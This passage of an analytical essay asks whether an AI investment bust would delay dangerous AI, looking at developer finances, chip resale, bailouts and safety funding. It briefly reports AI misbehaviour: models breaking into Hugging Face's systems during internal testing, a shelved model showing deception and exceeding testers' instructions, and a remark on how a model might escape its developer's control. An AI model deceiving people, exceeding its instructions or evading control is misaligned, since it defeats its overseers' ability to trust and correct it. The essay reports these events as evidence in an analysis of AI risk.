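A bust would therefore delay a danger very little if it requires AI that can complete one-month tasks, and by two years if it requires AI that can complete three-year tasks. Nobody knows which horizon corresponds to which danger. METR's tests mostly cover software, where models are unusually strong, so they are better evidence about cyberattack and automated research than about biological weapons, which also involve laboratory work that no software test measures.

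An attacker can retry a failed break-in, but a model trying to escape its developer's control might get caught the first time it failed, so it would need to be much more reliable. Because models take longer to reach high reliability, a slowdown would probably delay loss of control more than it would delay further cyberattacks.

Models may already be close to some capability thresholds. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thought these models had plausibly already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

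Developers can also make an existing model more capable without a larger pretraining run. They can give it better tools, let it work longer on each problem or train it further on problems with checkable answers. OpenAI went from GPT-4o to o3 with almost no improvement in pretraining loss. In a bust, a developer that couldn't afford to train a bigger base model could still try to get similar gains from the one it had.

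## Who could still build dangerous AI after a bust?

A bust would hurt some AI developers far more than others. Dangerous AI would exist as soon as one of them built it, so the risk depends more on the best-funded survivor than on the average company.

### The hyperscalers without lenders

Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and Google's parent Alphabet spent about $210 billion on capital investment in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier (Fitzgerald, 2026, *Follow the CAPEX*). Free cash flow is the cash a business generates minus what it pays for buildings and equipment. A company with negative free cash flow has to use savings or outside money. The table shows Fitzgerald's spending figures alongside free cash flow figures from 王 (2026), *五家科技巨头财报出炉，三家自由现金流为负*.

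| Third quarter of 2026 | Capital spending ($ billion) | Free cash flow ($ billion) | Cut needed to match its own cash flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 78.7 | −33.5 | 43% |
| Alphabet | 51.4 | −9.1 | 18% |
| Meta | 34.9 | −2.1 | 6% |
| Microsoft | 45.2 | +18.6 | None |

The percentages are approximate, because some of the spending figures include leases that cost little cash at signing. If lending stopped and each company cut its spending to match its own cash flow, the four would spend about $165 billion a quarter, or 21% less. But a single quarter's figures exaggerate Amazon's shortfall, because it receives the most cash from customers at the end of the year. Newsroom America's *Amazon Posts Record 13.9% Operating Margin as AWS Sales Jump 39%* (2026) reports that Amazon's operations brought in $168.3 billion in the 12 months to September, and that it spent $42.4 billion more than that.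 On that basis, Amazon would need to cut its spending by only a fifth, and the four together by about an eighth.

They could also draw on savings. According to *Meta joins Big Tech's negative free cash flow club* (Phillips, 2026), Meta has over $82 billion in cash and securities, enough to cover a shortfall as large as the third quarter's every quarter for almost ten years.

A lending freeze would do more damage to their growth plans. Fitzgerald thinks the four companies are likely to spend about $1 trillion in 2027. Without lenders, they could afford roughly $660 billion to $740 billion, close to what they expect to spend in 2026. That resembles the case in which chip sales stay flat, where the stock of computing power still grows 1.8-fold in a year.

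They also have debts to repay. FactSet (2026), a financial data company, found that new borrowing by these four and Oracle rose from 9% of their capital spending in fiscal 2024 to 32% by mid-2026, bringing their total debt to about $700 billion. If a tenth of that fell due each year and nobody would refinance it, they would have to find another $70 billion a year. Four of the five could manage, since each owes no more than about a year's earnings before interest, tax and depreciation. Oracle is much weaker. It borrowed heavily to build capacity for OpenAI, and in July S&P cut its credit rating to one step above speculative grade.

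These estimates depend on customers continuing to pay. FactSet warns that the hyperscalers depend heavily on OpenAI and Anthropic, and Anthropic alone has promised Amazon, Google and Microsoft at least $276 billion. If Anthropic couldn't pay, their cloud revenue would suffer just as lenders withdrew. Most of the hyperscalers' cash comes from elsewhere, but a recession would hurt advertising and shopping too.

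Shareholders might also demand deeper cuts than the companies need to make. Alphabet's shares fell more than 12% on 29 October, after it reported negative free cash flow. Mark Zuckerberg, who controls Meta, can ignore such pressure more easily than most chief executives.

Even after a large cut, any of the four could probably still train a frontier model, since even OpenAI and Anthropic use only a small share of the world's AI compute. A hyperscaler that lost its cloud customers would have plenty of spare chips for training.

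### Developers that might need a buyer

Anthropic depends less on investors than its losses suggest. Its operations brought in $6.6 billion of cash in the first nine months of 2026, despite an operating loss of about $1.3 billion, according to 财联社's *白宫高官再为AI行情“撑腰* (2026). A company can take in cash while reporting a loss because some costs, such as shares given to staff, use no cash, and some customers pay in advance. But that cash flow reflects only the computing bills of those nine months, and Anthropic has promised to pay $69.8 billion over the following year.

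If a frontier developer ran out of money, a richer company might buy it. In early November, as technology shares were falling, Kevin Hassett, the White House's chief economic adviser, said that wealthy companies already hold shares and debt across the industry and could fund or buy a firm in trouble. Hassett was trying to calm investors, but such companies do have a reason to step in. Amazon and Google own shares in Anthropic and are among its largest suppliers, so if Anthropic failed, they would lose both an investment and a customer.

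Price would probably not stop a large technology company from buying an AI developer after a bust. In June 2026, *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%* (Stan, 2026) put OpenAI's value at $850 billion. If that fell by 80%, OpenAI would cost $170 billion, less than the $220 billion Amazon plans for capital spending in 2026. Competition regulators might object to a purchase, but a purchase is not always necessary. In 2024, Microsoft hired most of the staff of the AI start-up Inflection and licensed its models without buying the company.

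Mergers would leave fewer developers with more compute each. If five developers had 20 units of computing power each, and two failed and the other three split the failed developers' chips equally, each survivor would have about 33 units, two-thirds more than before, without any new chips. If time horizons rise with training compute as they did in the Llama and Qwen tests, two-thirds more compute would lengthen them by about a quarter. This gain would happen only once, but it would come when new chips had become hard to pay for.

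### What happens to a failed neocloud's chips

Neoclouds, which rent out chips bought with borrowed money, are more exposed to a bust than hyperscalers. The neocloud CoreWeave lost $709 million in the third quarter of 2026, according to 财联社. Nvidia has often invested in such customers and backed their loans, but it now says it will be "disciplined and selective" about doing so (Croucher, 2026, *The AI crash is what the revolution needs*).

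Lenders to a neocloud usually have a claim on its chips. If it stops paying, they can seize the chips and sell them or find another company to rent them out. The chips can keep working under either of the two main kinds of American bankruptcy. As *Democrats Push to Prevent Taxpayer Bailouts for AI Companies* (Luckey, 2026) explains, a company in Chapter 11 keeps operating while it renegotiates its debts, and a company in Chapter 7 generally sells its assets to repay creditors.

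A forced sale can make computing power cheaper. Suppose a neocloud pays $1 billion for chips that last five years, and spends $100 million a year on electricity and staff. Ignoring interest, it must charge at least $300 million a year to break even. Now suppose it fails after one year, and its lenders sell the chips for $400 million. The new owner has the same running costs but only $400 million to recover over the remaining four years, so it can break even by charging $200 million a year, a third less.

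The price would drop that far only if few customers wanted the chips, and in that case the surviving companies would be losing customers too. FactSet found that rents and second-hand prices were holding up well for Nvidia's A100 and H100, which came out three to six years ago, partly because computing power is scarce. If a neocloud with too much debt failed while its chips were still in demand, its rivals would have to pay nearly full price for them.

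Contracts could also prevent a frontier developer with cash from getting the chips. If a customer has agreed to pay a good price for several years, the new owner will want to keep that customer, so the developer might have to wait or buy out the lease.

Chips are little use without electricity, and getting a new grid connection is slow, so lenders will usually get a better price by selling the chips together with a powered building. A joint sale is harder when different lenders have claims on the chips and the building, because both groups must agree. The most likely buyer of chips sold separately is a company that already has a building with spare power, such as a hyperscaler.

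Delay is expensive because chips lose value quickly. At the historical rate of improvement, a dollar buys 2.2 times as much computing power after three years, so a three-year-old chip should sell for less than half its original price, even if it would last as long as a new one. If creditors spend a year in court over chips with four useful years left, they waste a quarter of that time.

Chip resale would help a few rich survivors more than newcomers. It could support frontier development for two or three years, but after that somebody would have to buy new chips.

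### Would the US government step in?

A government doesn't need a profit, so it could keep funding AI after investors stop. People disagree about whether the United States would.

In an April 2025 forum post, *We're not prepared for an AI market crash*, Remmelt expected a crash to leave AI companies short of money and easier to restrict. Karthik Tadepalli replied that the US government would probably prop them up, since even a "normal government" would want American companies to beat their Chinese rivals. Remmelt disagreed, but said he might change his mind if the government offered funding on the scale of the $280 billion CHIPS Act. That sum would cover Anthropic's $69.8 billion of payments four times over, so the government could easily afford to rescue one or two developers.

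The journalist Brian Merchant also expected government help, speaking on the podcast *What Are the Implications if the AI Boom Turns to Bust?* (Hendrix, 2025). The Trump administration had just taken 10% of the chipmaker Intel, and Merchant could easily imagine the state taking a stake in OpenAI or guaranteeing its debts if the company got into trouble. By June 2026, President Trump was considering public stakes in AI companies, although Stan noted that no legal mechanism for this existed. OpenAI then reportedly offered to donate 1% to 5% of its shares (Free Press Journal, *OpenAI Proposes Handing Over Up To 5% Stake To US Government*). The donation would bring OpenAI no cash but would give the government a financial interest in its survival.

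On the same podcast, Sarah West, co-director of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, argued that the government was already supporting AI companies. She also co-wrote a newspaper article that the institute lists under the title "You May Already Be Bailing Out the AI Business". On the podcast, she pointed out that OpenAI's finance chief had just mentioned a government "backstop" for data-centre financing. OpenAI quickly retreated from the remark, but it had already published letters asking for federal loan guarantees. The remark and the letters show that OpenAI wanted government help but not that it was receiving any.

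Better evidence came a year later. In *How Congress’s Permitting Bill Doubles as an AI Bailout*, Gyauch-Lewis and Scherer (2026) use the law professor Cheryl Block's distinction between overt bailouts, which give companies money or guarantees, and covert ones, which help them through looser rules, lower taxes or protection from competition. Their examples of covert bailouts include a bill the Senate approved in November 2026 that would make it easier to build data centres, the financial regulator's decision to exempt some data-centre debt from important rules, and White House pressure to limit companies' liability for cyber incidents.

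These measures help the industry, but most of them wouldn't save a developer in a financing freeze, because a building permit doesn't provide money for chips. Looser debt rules could matter more because they make it easier to spread risky loans through the financial system. The more savers and banks stood to lose from a default, the harder it would be to refuse a rescue.

Opponents of a rescue don't want taxpayers to cover the losses of rich investors. On 28 October, Democratic representatives Greg Casar and Maxine Waters proposed a resolution against federal rescues of AI companies and of financial institutions that fail because of their AI investments. After the midterms, the Revolving Door Project's *RDP Calls for Closing the Door to Any Possibility of AI Bailout* (2026) urged Democrats to rule out public money under any circumstances. But bankruptcy, which Casar and Waters prefer, wouldn't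 necessarily stop development. A developer could keep training models under Chapter 11 if somebody paid for the computing power, or sell its models and chips to a richer rival.

The administration says no rescue will be necessary. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent dismissed the idea of "systemic" risks in October (Ruberry, 2026, *US Treasury Secretary Bessent dismisses AI bubble fears*). On 29 November, Hassett again defended the industry, citing its profits. Neither statement rules out a rescue if the officials turn out to be wrong.

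Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and take control in January 2027. Casar wants an early vote on the resolution, which would not be binding. A large rescue is less likely than it was before the election because the new majority could refuse to fund it. But the president will still control federal agencies, which can buy AI services with money Congress has already approved.

Politicians may also change their minds in a crisis. In September 2008, the US House of Representatives voted down a $700 billion bank rescue. Share prices plunged, and the House passed an amended version four days later. AI companies are less essential to the economy than banks were, but their shares make up a large part of many people's retirement savings. A government could protect those savers without rescuing the developers, which wouldn't fund any new models.

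National security could justify direct government control of AI developers. The Defense Production Act already lets the president require companies to put certain government orders first. Seizing a company would be harder. The Supreme Court ruled that President Truman had no authority to take over the steel mills during the Korean War, so a president who wanted to take over an AI company would probably need a new law. But officials might not need to seize a bankrupt developer, because they could block a foreign buyer and then pay the company to continue as a defence contractor.

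### Chinese developers

An American bust would not directly cut off the money behind Chinese AI. Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance can pay for models with income from their shopping, gaming and advertising businesses, much as Google does. DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund, High-Flyer, whose profits paid for its early work. National and local governments support the industry through investment funds, subsidised computing power and cheap loans, and can keep doing so when private investors lose interest.

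Chinese companies wouldn't escape a bust entirely. Their share prices would probably fall along with American ones, local governments have heavy debts, and smaller Chinese developers also need investors. But the large companies are limited mainly by their access to advanced chips, which US export controls restrict. A bust wouldn't necessarily reduce that access, and it might increase it if chipmakers that had lost American customers pressed the US government for permission to sell more to China.

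The best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, come mostly from China and are some months behind the best closed models. OpenAI released Astra in September 2026. If the gap were six months, an open-weight model with similar cyber abilities would appear around March 2027. A bust that began that January would hardly have reduced anyone's computing power by then.

The gap might change after a bust. Chinese developers learn from the methods and outputs of American models, so they would probably slow down if the Americans did. But they might catch up first, because repeating a result is easier than achieving it for the first time. A developer short of money might also stop giving its models away, and the Chinese government could forbid the release of a model it considered dangerous.

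### Models that already exist

Nobody can recall an open model's weights once other people have downloaded them, and the copies still work if the developer goes bankrupt. Users can often remove the model's safeguards with a little further training. The weights of a closed model like Astra stay with the developer or whoever buys its assets.

Using a model costs far less than training it. Training a standard language model takes about six operations per parameter for each token, or piece of text, in the training data, while generating a token takes about two. Training on 30 trillion tokens therefore takes about as many operations as generating 90 trillion. An attacker who needed to generate 100 million tokens would use about 1/900,000 of the computing power used for training. If training cost $900 million, the attack would cost about $1,000, or $10,000 if the attacker's chips were one-tenth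 as efficient.

Serving hundreds of millions of customers is still expensive, and a bankrupt company might have to stop. But a criminal group or an intelligence agency needs only enough computing power for its own work.

### One developer is enough

For abilities that no model has yet, everything depends on which developer gets there first. If T₁, T₂ and so on are the times each developer needs after a bust, dangerous AI arrives at:

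T = min(T₁, T₂, …, Tₙ)

If a bust delays every developer but one by ten years, dangerous AI can still arrive as soon as the remaining developer builds it. To prevent dangerous AI for five years, a bust must keep every developer below the threshold for that whole period.

Suppose an ability needs four times a developer's present computing power, and that progress in methods keeps step with compute. At recent rates of growth, the developer would get there in 18 months. If its chip stock and purchases are in the same proportion as the world's, and none of its chips wear out, a bust would have these effects:

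| After the bust, the developer | Time to reach the ability |
|---|---|
| Keeps growing at the old rate | 18 months |
| Keeps its chip purchases flat, but doubles its stock at once by buying a failed rival's chips | 29 months |
| Keeps its chip purchases flat | 44 months |
| Halves its chip purchases | 87 months |
| Buys no more chips | Never, from extra compute alone |

A developer that relied on lenders might end up in the last row. A hyperscaler could plausibly keep its purchases flat. If it also bought a failed rival's chips, the bust would delay the ability by only 11 months. Automated AI research could shorten all these times.

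The more developers that could still build dangerous AI, the less likely a bust is to stop them all. If there were five and a bust had an 80% chance of holding back each one for five years, it would hold back all five only 33% of the time (0.8⁵), assuming the chances were independent. In reality, they are linked, because some causes of a bust would affect every developer. A technical plateau would stop both Anthropic and a Chinese state laboratory, whereas a rise in American interest rates might stop only the companies that needed to borrow.

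## Would AI companies short of money take more risks?

If a bust leaves a frontier developer short of money, some people expect its investors to insist on products that sell, which would slow the research most likely to lead to dangerous AI. But a company close to failure has little left to lose, so its managers might stake everything on a breakthrough or release a model before they have finished testing it.

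### The turn to products

The case for the first outcome comes from *Finance and AI Timelines*, an April 2025 LessWrong post responding to AI 2027, a scenario in which AI companies build superhuman AI within a few years while investors keep paying for it. The post argued that investors mainly hoped OpenAI would turn ChatGPT's fame into profits like those of Facebook and Instagram. At the time, investors valued OpenAI at $260 billion, Anthropic at $61.5 billion and Safe Superintelligence, a start-up that plans to sell nothing until it has built superintelligence, at $32 billion. If investors were paying for a chance at superintelligence, and the three companies had similar chances, their values should have been similar too.

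Investors like these tolerate losses while money is plentiful. The author expected them to demand profits in the next recession or long fall in share prices, and expected the companies to move staff and chips from research to products. The companies might sell advertising in a chatbot that replaces Google search, or hire sales staff and build customer service agents for businesses. An AI that does AI research would be especially unpopular with investors, because it would earn nothing until it led to AGI. The author thought all this could happen within 12 to 18 months, that is, by October 2026.

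In a reply, one commenter doubted that investors could force such a turn at OpenAI. Altman had prevailed over the board that fired him in 2023, and the company might run out of money before investors restrained him. The commenter also couldn't see what OpenAI could do to raise revenue that it wasn't already doing. It could become more profitable mainly by cutting research, but much of its research budget went on computing power, and it was planning to own data centres that it couldn't quickly repurpose. A second commenter pointed out that Google had just caught up with OpenAI while making large profits from its products, so frontier research could continue inside a profitable company even if the start-ups had to give it up.

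The long fall in prices didn't come within the 18 months, so the forecast hasn't been properly tested. OpenAI turned towards products anyway. In February 2026 it began showing advertisements in ChatGPT, which Altman had once called a "last resort" (Landymore, 2026, *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses*). By November business customers provided more than half of its revenue. The turn towards products didn't stop OpenAI from building Astra.

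The post's weakest assumption is that a product company and a company automating AI research need very different AI. Anthropic won its business customers largely with coding tools, and writing code is a large part of AI research. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) concluded from the company's October filing for its share offering that automated AI research is the core of its business plan, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals without it. Investors who pushed such a company towards its best-selling product might speed up the research that the post expected them to cut. The post's argument works better for research that needs years of very large training runs before it earns anything.

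### Gambling with the lenders' money

The second outcome follows from how a company's gains and losses are split between its owners and lenders. Jensen and Meckling's *Theory of the Firm* (1976) is the classic account of how debt can encourage owners to take risks. Lenders get back at most what they are owed, and the owners keep whatever is left. If the company fails, the owners lose their shares but don't have to repay the lenders with their own money. If the company ends up worth V and owes D, the owners receive V − D or zero, whichever is larger.

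Suppose a company owes 100. It can follow a safe plan that yields 90, or a risky one that has a 30% chance of yielding 200 and otherwise yields nothing.

| | Total | Lenders receive | Owners receive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe plan | 90 | 90 | 0 |
| Risky plan succeeds (30% chance) | 200 | 100 | 100 |
| Risky plan fails (70% chance) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Risky plan on average | 60 | 30 | 30 |

The risky plan is worth a third less overall, but it is the only one that can leave the owners anything. On average, the owners gain 30 by choosing it and the lenders lose 60.

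Owners can prefer the risky plan even when the company is solvent. If it owed 50, the safe plan would repay the lenders in full and leave the owners 40. The risky plan would leave them 150 if it succeeded and 45 on average, which is slightly better. With these numbers, the owners prefer the safe plan only if the debt is below about 43. Lenders know this, so they charge more interest or restrict what the borrower may do. Jensen and Meckling argued that the owners bear these costs in the end.

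An AI developer short of money might gamble by using its remaining computer chips for automated AI research instead of serving customers, the opposite of shifting toward products. It might also release a model early, hoping to win enough customers to pay its next bill.

Early release also puts outsiders at risk, and a company can have too little to lose to prevent that harm, even if it has no debt. Suppose that releasing a model today carries a 1% chance of a disaster that costs $100 billion, that the developer would be liable for the damage, and that three more months of testing would remove the risk but cost the developer $500 million in lost sales. If the developer is worth $500 billion, releasing the model today costs it $1 billion on average (1% of $100 billion), so it does better to test. If the developer is worth $5 billion, its owners can lose at most that amount, so release costs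 them only $50 million on average, which is less than the cost of testing. A large enough fall in a company's value could therefore remove its incentive to test. Some disasters would cost more than any company is worth, so even the richest developer has too little financial reason to prevent them.

The comparison with gambling fits some kinds of corner-cutting less well. The risky plan in the example could bring a large gain, but skipping a test only saves a developer some time and computing power. Skipping the test is worth the risk only if the release date could decide whether the company survives. Cuts to safety staff are more like ordinary cost-cutting, and a company that had turned to products might make them too.

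Frontier developers have also raised most of their money by selling shares, which they never have to repay. But their contracts for computing power work somewhat like debt, because many of the payments are due even if business is bad.

### Profits and accidents at American airlines

No frontier developer has yet run out of money while it had a model as capable as Astra, so the best evidence comes from other industries. Airlines are a useful comparison because they often lose money and authorities record their accidents.

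*Profitability and Product Quality* (Rose, 1990) compared the accident rates of 35 large American passenger airlines between 1957 and 1986 with each airline's operating margin (profit before interest and tax as a share of revenue) the year before. It used the previous year's margin because accidents cost money, so low profits in the same year could be a result of the accident. It also adjusted for the length of flights, the airline's experience, its share of international flights, the dangers of flying in Alaska, and anything that affected all airlines in a given year.

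More profitable airlines had fewer accidents. A margin 7.6 percentage points higher, which is one standard deviation, went with 7.4% fewer accidents. At the rates of the early 1980s, that meant 3.17 accidents per million departures instead of 3.42. This estimate narrowly misses statistical significance at the 5% level. But when Rose compared each airline only with its own record in other years, the estimated effect was larger and more precise. So the link probably doesn't exist only because some managers are good at both making money and keeping planes safe.

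The effect was strongest for the 15 smallest airlines. Rose found no clear effect for the six largest, which included American, Delta and United, but accidents were too rare for her to be sure that the groups differed. The difference was clearer in data on less serious incidents from 1981 to 1986. At small airlines, each extra percentage point of margin was associated with 4% to 8% fewer reported incidents, while at the largest airlines higher margins were associated with slightly more. Incident reports are less reliable than accident records because airlines have some choice about what to report.

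Rose suggested that large airlines may find it easier to raise money, or that safety inspectors may watch them more closely. She couldn't tell whether the weaker airlines were gambling or lacked the money for better maintenance.

A later study of 133 American airlines between 1990 and 2007, by Peter Madsen of Brigham Young University, complicates Rose's result. According to BYU News, he found that airlines were safest when their financial results were much better or much worse than in the recent past. Each 10% gap between an airline's results and its profit goal, in either direction, went with a 7% lower chance of an accident. Managers just short of a target may be tempted to trim spending on safety, while those far below it can't reach it that way. Rose looked at the level of profit, while Madsen looked at its distance from a goal. If Madsen's pattern holds for AI companies, the most dangerous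 time may be before a bust, when a company is narrowly missing a forecast it has given to investors.

Frontier developers' access to money is more like that of the large airlines, which is mildly reassuring. But no agency inspects them as closely as the Federal Aviation Administration inspects airlines, and inspection may be why the large airlines stayed safe in bad years. Airlines also know from long experience which kinds of maintenance prevent crashes, whereas AI developers are still working out which tests matter.

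### OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic, the two largest independent developers, are in very different financial positions. The figures for OpenAI come from documents described in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026). *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) summarises the company's filing, which is the source of the Anthropic figures.

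| Third quarter of 2026 | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $10 billion | $17 billion |
| Growth since the second quarter | Almost 50% | 47% |
| Adjusted operating profit or loss | −$10.9 billion | About +$2.5 billion |
| Adjusted operating margin | −109% | +15% |

The adjusted figures leave out some large costs, including the shares the companies give their staff. Those shares cost OpenAI another $2.6 billion, according to 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026), which would bring its loss to $13.5 billion. Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million after counting staff shares and $2 billion of charges for matching its employees' donations. Its net loss was $23.3 billion, but most of that was a non-cash accounting charge. The two companies' revenue figures aren't quite comparable, because Anthropic counts all its sales through cloud companies, while OpenAI counts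 only its share of some such sales.

Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, before its share offering, about twice what it has promised to pay over the following year. OpenAI depends much more on new investors. It was completing a funding round that valued it at $1.25 trillion, but the first part brought in only $11 billion, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). That would cover about three months of adjusted losses. So a financing freeze would probably put OpenAI under pressure well before Anthropic.

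In August 2026, OpenAI looked more careful than Anthropic despite its larger losses, the opposite of what we would expect if losses simply made companies reckless. After its models broke into Hugging Face's systems, OpenAI paused some of its frontier training for two weeks and held back certain larger runs until 28 August while it tightened security. Only days before OpenAI announced a pause, Anthropic had insisted that its own safety measures were good enough for it not to slow down, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). However, OpenAI had just had a serious incident and Anthropic hadn't, so the difference may have had little to do with money.

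The next month, on 28 September, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a successor to Astra planned for October. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, explained that the model had shown high levels of deception in tests (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). It had also gone beyond what testers asked without checking back with them. OpenAI made this decision in a quarter when it lost more than a dollar for every dollar it earned.

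OpenAI's decision to cancel GPT-6.1 Astra counts against a simple link between financial losses and recklessness, but the company may have given up little by making it. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, reports that OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and two more models, Sol and Luna, the week before. It had plenty of new products to sell, and investors were still willing to fund it.

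OpenAI also had a commercial reason to hold the model back. A business that gives an AI agent access to its files and accounts doesn't want one that lies or exceeds its instructions, so a shift toward products could make AI safer in this respect. But customers have much less reason to pay for safeguards against dangers they don't notice, such as a model that helps a stranger make a biological weapon. A better test of OpenAI's caution would be whether it held back a model that customers liked but its safety staff objected to, when it had a large bill to pay and nothing else new to sell.

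### Tests, staff and promises

Some of the clearest evidence of weaker safety work at OpenAI dates from a time when it could raise money easily. In April 2025, people familiar with its testing told the Financial Times that competition had cut the time testers had to examine new models from months to days. Less than two weeks earlier, OpenAI had announced a funding round of up to $40 billion.

The same month, OpenAI revised its *Preparedness Framework* and added that "we may adjust our requirements" if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, as Fortune (2025) reported. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had really changed, publicly disclose the adjustment, and still keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. Even under these conditions, if a developer near bankruptcy released a dangerous model with few safeguards, OpenAI could relax its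 own without being short of money itself.

OpenAI's testing became stricter in at least some respects in 2026. When the company couldn't rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level for cyberattack, it expanded its safety tests and stopped internal work that didn't meet tougher security rules, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI's safety overview for Astra reports that the company also introduced an alignment test that can block a model before OpenAI's own staff use it. Testing before internal use matters because the Hugging Face break-in happened during internal testing.

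There is little evidence on safety staffing. Intelligibberish's *Sam Altman Hands Off AI Safety to Build Data Centers* (2026), citing The Information, reported that OpenAI had dissolved its Mission Alignment team in February and later put safety under its chief research officer. Safety staff may find it harder to object to a model when they report to the person responsible for building it. But the reorganization doesn't show that OpenAI employs fewer safety researchers or gives them less computing power.

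Investors don't always push for more risk. According to The Daily Perspective's *OpenAI shelves ChatGPT adult mode, pivoting away from consumer gambles* (2026), OpenAI dropped a planned erotic version of ChatGPT in March 2026 after some investors and employees objected, citing safety and the company's other priorities. The episode shows that investors may worry about scandal as well as revenue, though a side product is much easier to give up than a frontier model.

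Anthropic's record is mixed as well. Mowshowitz thinks its filing plays down both the dangers of AI and the company's willingness to pay real costs for safety. He also reads it as saying that Anthropic won't slow down on its own but wants the whole industry to slow down together. A month later, the company paused the general release of new advanced models, which will cost it some sales but doesn't require it to stop building them.

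### What would push a company one way or the other

Debt makes gambling more attractive, but a company that still hopes to raise money has to please potential funders, who can insist on products and profits. Once nobody will invest on any terms, it has no reason to please them. A developer might therefore turn to products early in a bust and gamble only if that failed. Even then, it would need enough cash or computing power for one more attempt, and lenders who couldn't stop it.

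A company that needs money is less able to delay a release when its rivals are close behind. Suppose a new model earns its developer an extra $1 billion a month until a rival matches it, and the developer must pay a cloud company $2.5 billion at the end of the year. If the rival is three months behind, releasing the model now brings in $3 billion, enough to pay the bill. If the developer spends a month on further tests, it earns only $2 billion and can't pay. If the rival is a year behind, the developer can spend the month on tests and still earn $11 billion. The danger is greatest when a company has both large bills and close rivals, as an independent developer would if a bust cut off its funding but left Google's intact. A bust that ruined several developers at once would relieve some of the pressure on the survivors.

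Legal duties make some safety work harder to cut. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework that links its safety practices to Californian and European requirements, and noted that some of its internal practices go further than the law demands. Those extra practices are probably the most at risk, because managers could drop them to save money without breaking the law.

Founder control makes a turn to products less likely, because investors can't easily force one. At Anthropic, a special share gives the seven co-founders 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters, according to the company's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). A separate trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company, can elect most of the board. The company also has a legal duty to balance shareholders' financial interests against the public benefit. These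 arrangements would let Anthropic's leaders refuse to release a profitable model they thought unsafe.

They would also let the leaders keep spending on frontier research after investors wanted them to stop. Founders who believe that AI will be safer if their company builds it first may see a desperate push for the lead as the responsible choice. Mowshowitz notes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, so outsiders might be unable to prevent it. But the leaders would still need money for chips, and if Anthropic ran out of cash, Google and Amazon could demand changes before agreeing to keep its models running.

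## Would a bust make governments and safety groups less able to respond?

A developer that cuts corners after a bust is more dangerous if nobody outside the company is checking its work. In the United States, that checking depends largely on legislators who take the danger seriously and on non-profit groups funded by donations. Some people expect a bust to weaken both, while others think it would be the best chance in years to regulate the industry.

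### Donors who own AI shares

Benjamin Todd, who thought past investment would keep computing power growing for a while, warned in 2024 that a crash could reduce funding for AI safety. Many donors own AI shares, and other shares and cryptocurrencies would probably fall at the same time, so donors might lose half their wealth. Effective altruism, the movement behind much of the funding for AI safety, had already lost a leading backer, Sam Bankman-Fried, when his cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in 2022. Todd expected an AI crash to hurt funding less than FTX's collapse had, but he thought cuts to projects could lower morale and lead to public quarrels that would attract hostile press.

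Some donors hold AI shares so that they have more to give if AI advances quickly. This works only if share prices rise and fall with AI progress. Suppose a donor's $1 billion of AI shares would grow to $3 billion in a boom with fast progress and shrink to $400 million in a bust with slow progress. The donor would then have the most money when the danger is greatest. But in a bust with fast progress, the donor would have only $400 million to address the same danger as in the boom.

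Safety funding also depends heavily on one grantmaker, Coefficient Giving. According to *Two Coefficient Givings beat one twice as big*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, it gives at least ten times as much to AI safety as almost any other funder. Its founders are Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, who co-founded Facebook and invested early in Anthropic. Pollard (2026), in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, reports that the couple moved their Anthropic stake into a non-profit in 2025 to avoid profiting from it personally. The stake would still lose value if Anthropic's share price fell.

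Anthropic's staff may soon be a larger source. The company sold shares to the public in November 2026 at $83 each. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) describes an estimate that combines a charitable fund's 5% stake in the company, the shares employees have pledged to give away, and the shares Anthropic will add to match those pledges. The total was about $156 billion at $95 a share, and $144 billion four days later, when the price was $87.64. Fortune reported that by 4 December the price was about 45% above $83, which would make the same shares worth roughly $197 billion.

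Little of this money has reached anyone. Most employees can't sell or give away the bulk of their shares until spring 2027, so a fall in the share price before then would shrink their gifts before they could protect them. Anthropic's seven co-founders have also promised 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at $83 a share, but the company calls these promises "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent in its filing.

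Even so, the sums are so large that a severe price fall might leave safety groups richer than before the boom. If Anthropic's shares fell to 80% below $83, the fund, the employees' pledges and the matching shares would still be worth about $27 billion. Coefficient Giving has directed a little over $8 billion to all causes combined since 2014. Nobody knows how much of Anthropic's money will go to AI safety rather than, say, global health. Coefficient Giving's head told Semafor (*Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*) that the organisation had already spent more than twice as much in 2026 as in all of 2025, and had basically no idea what would come next. Groups that have hired staff expecting more money would suffer most from a bust.

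A boom creates a different problem for these groups. *EA as a Moloch nobody chose*, another forum post, discusses what happens when an AI company's employees become the main funders of the organisations meant to oversee it. Some groups are still willing to criticise Anthropic. On the day Anthropic priced its shares, the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, signed a statement accusing the company of racing to build AI that the company itself warns could escape human control (Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026)). If Anthropic's share price fell, safety groups would depend less on its staff for funding, but they would also have less money.

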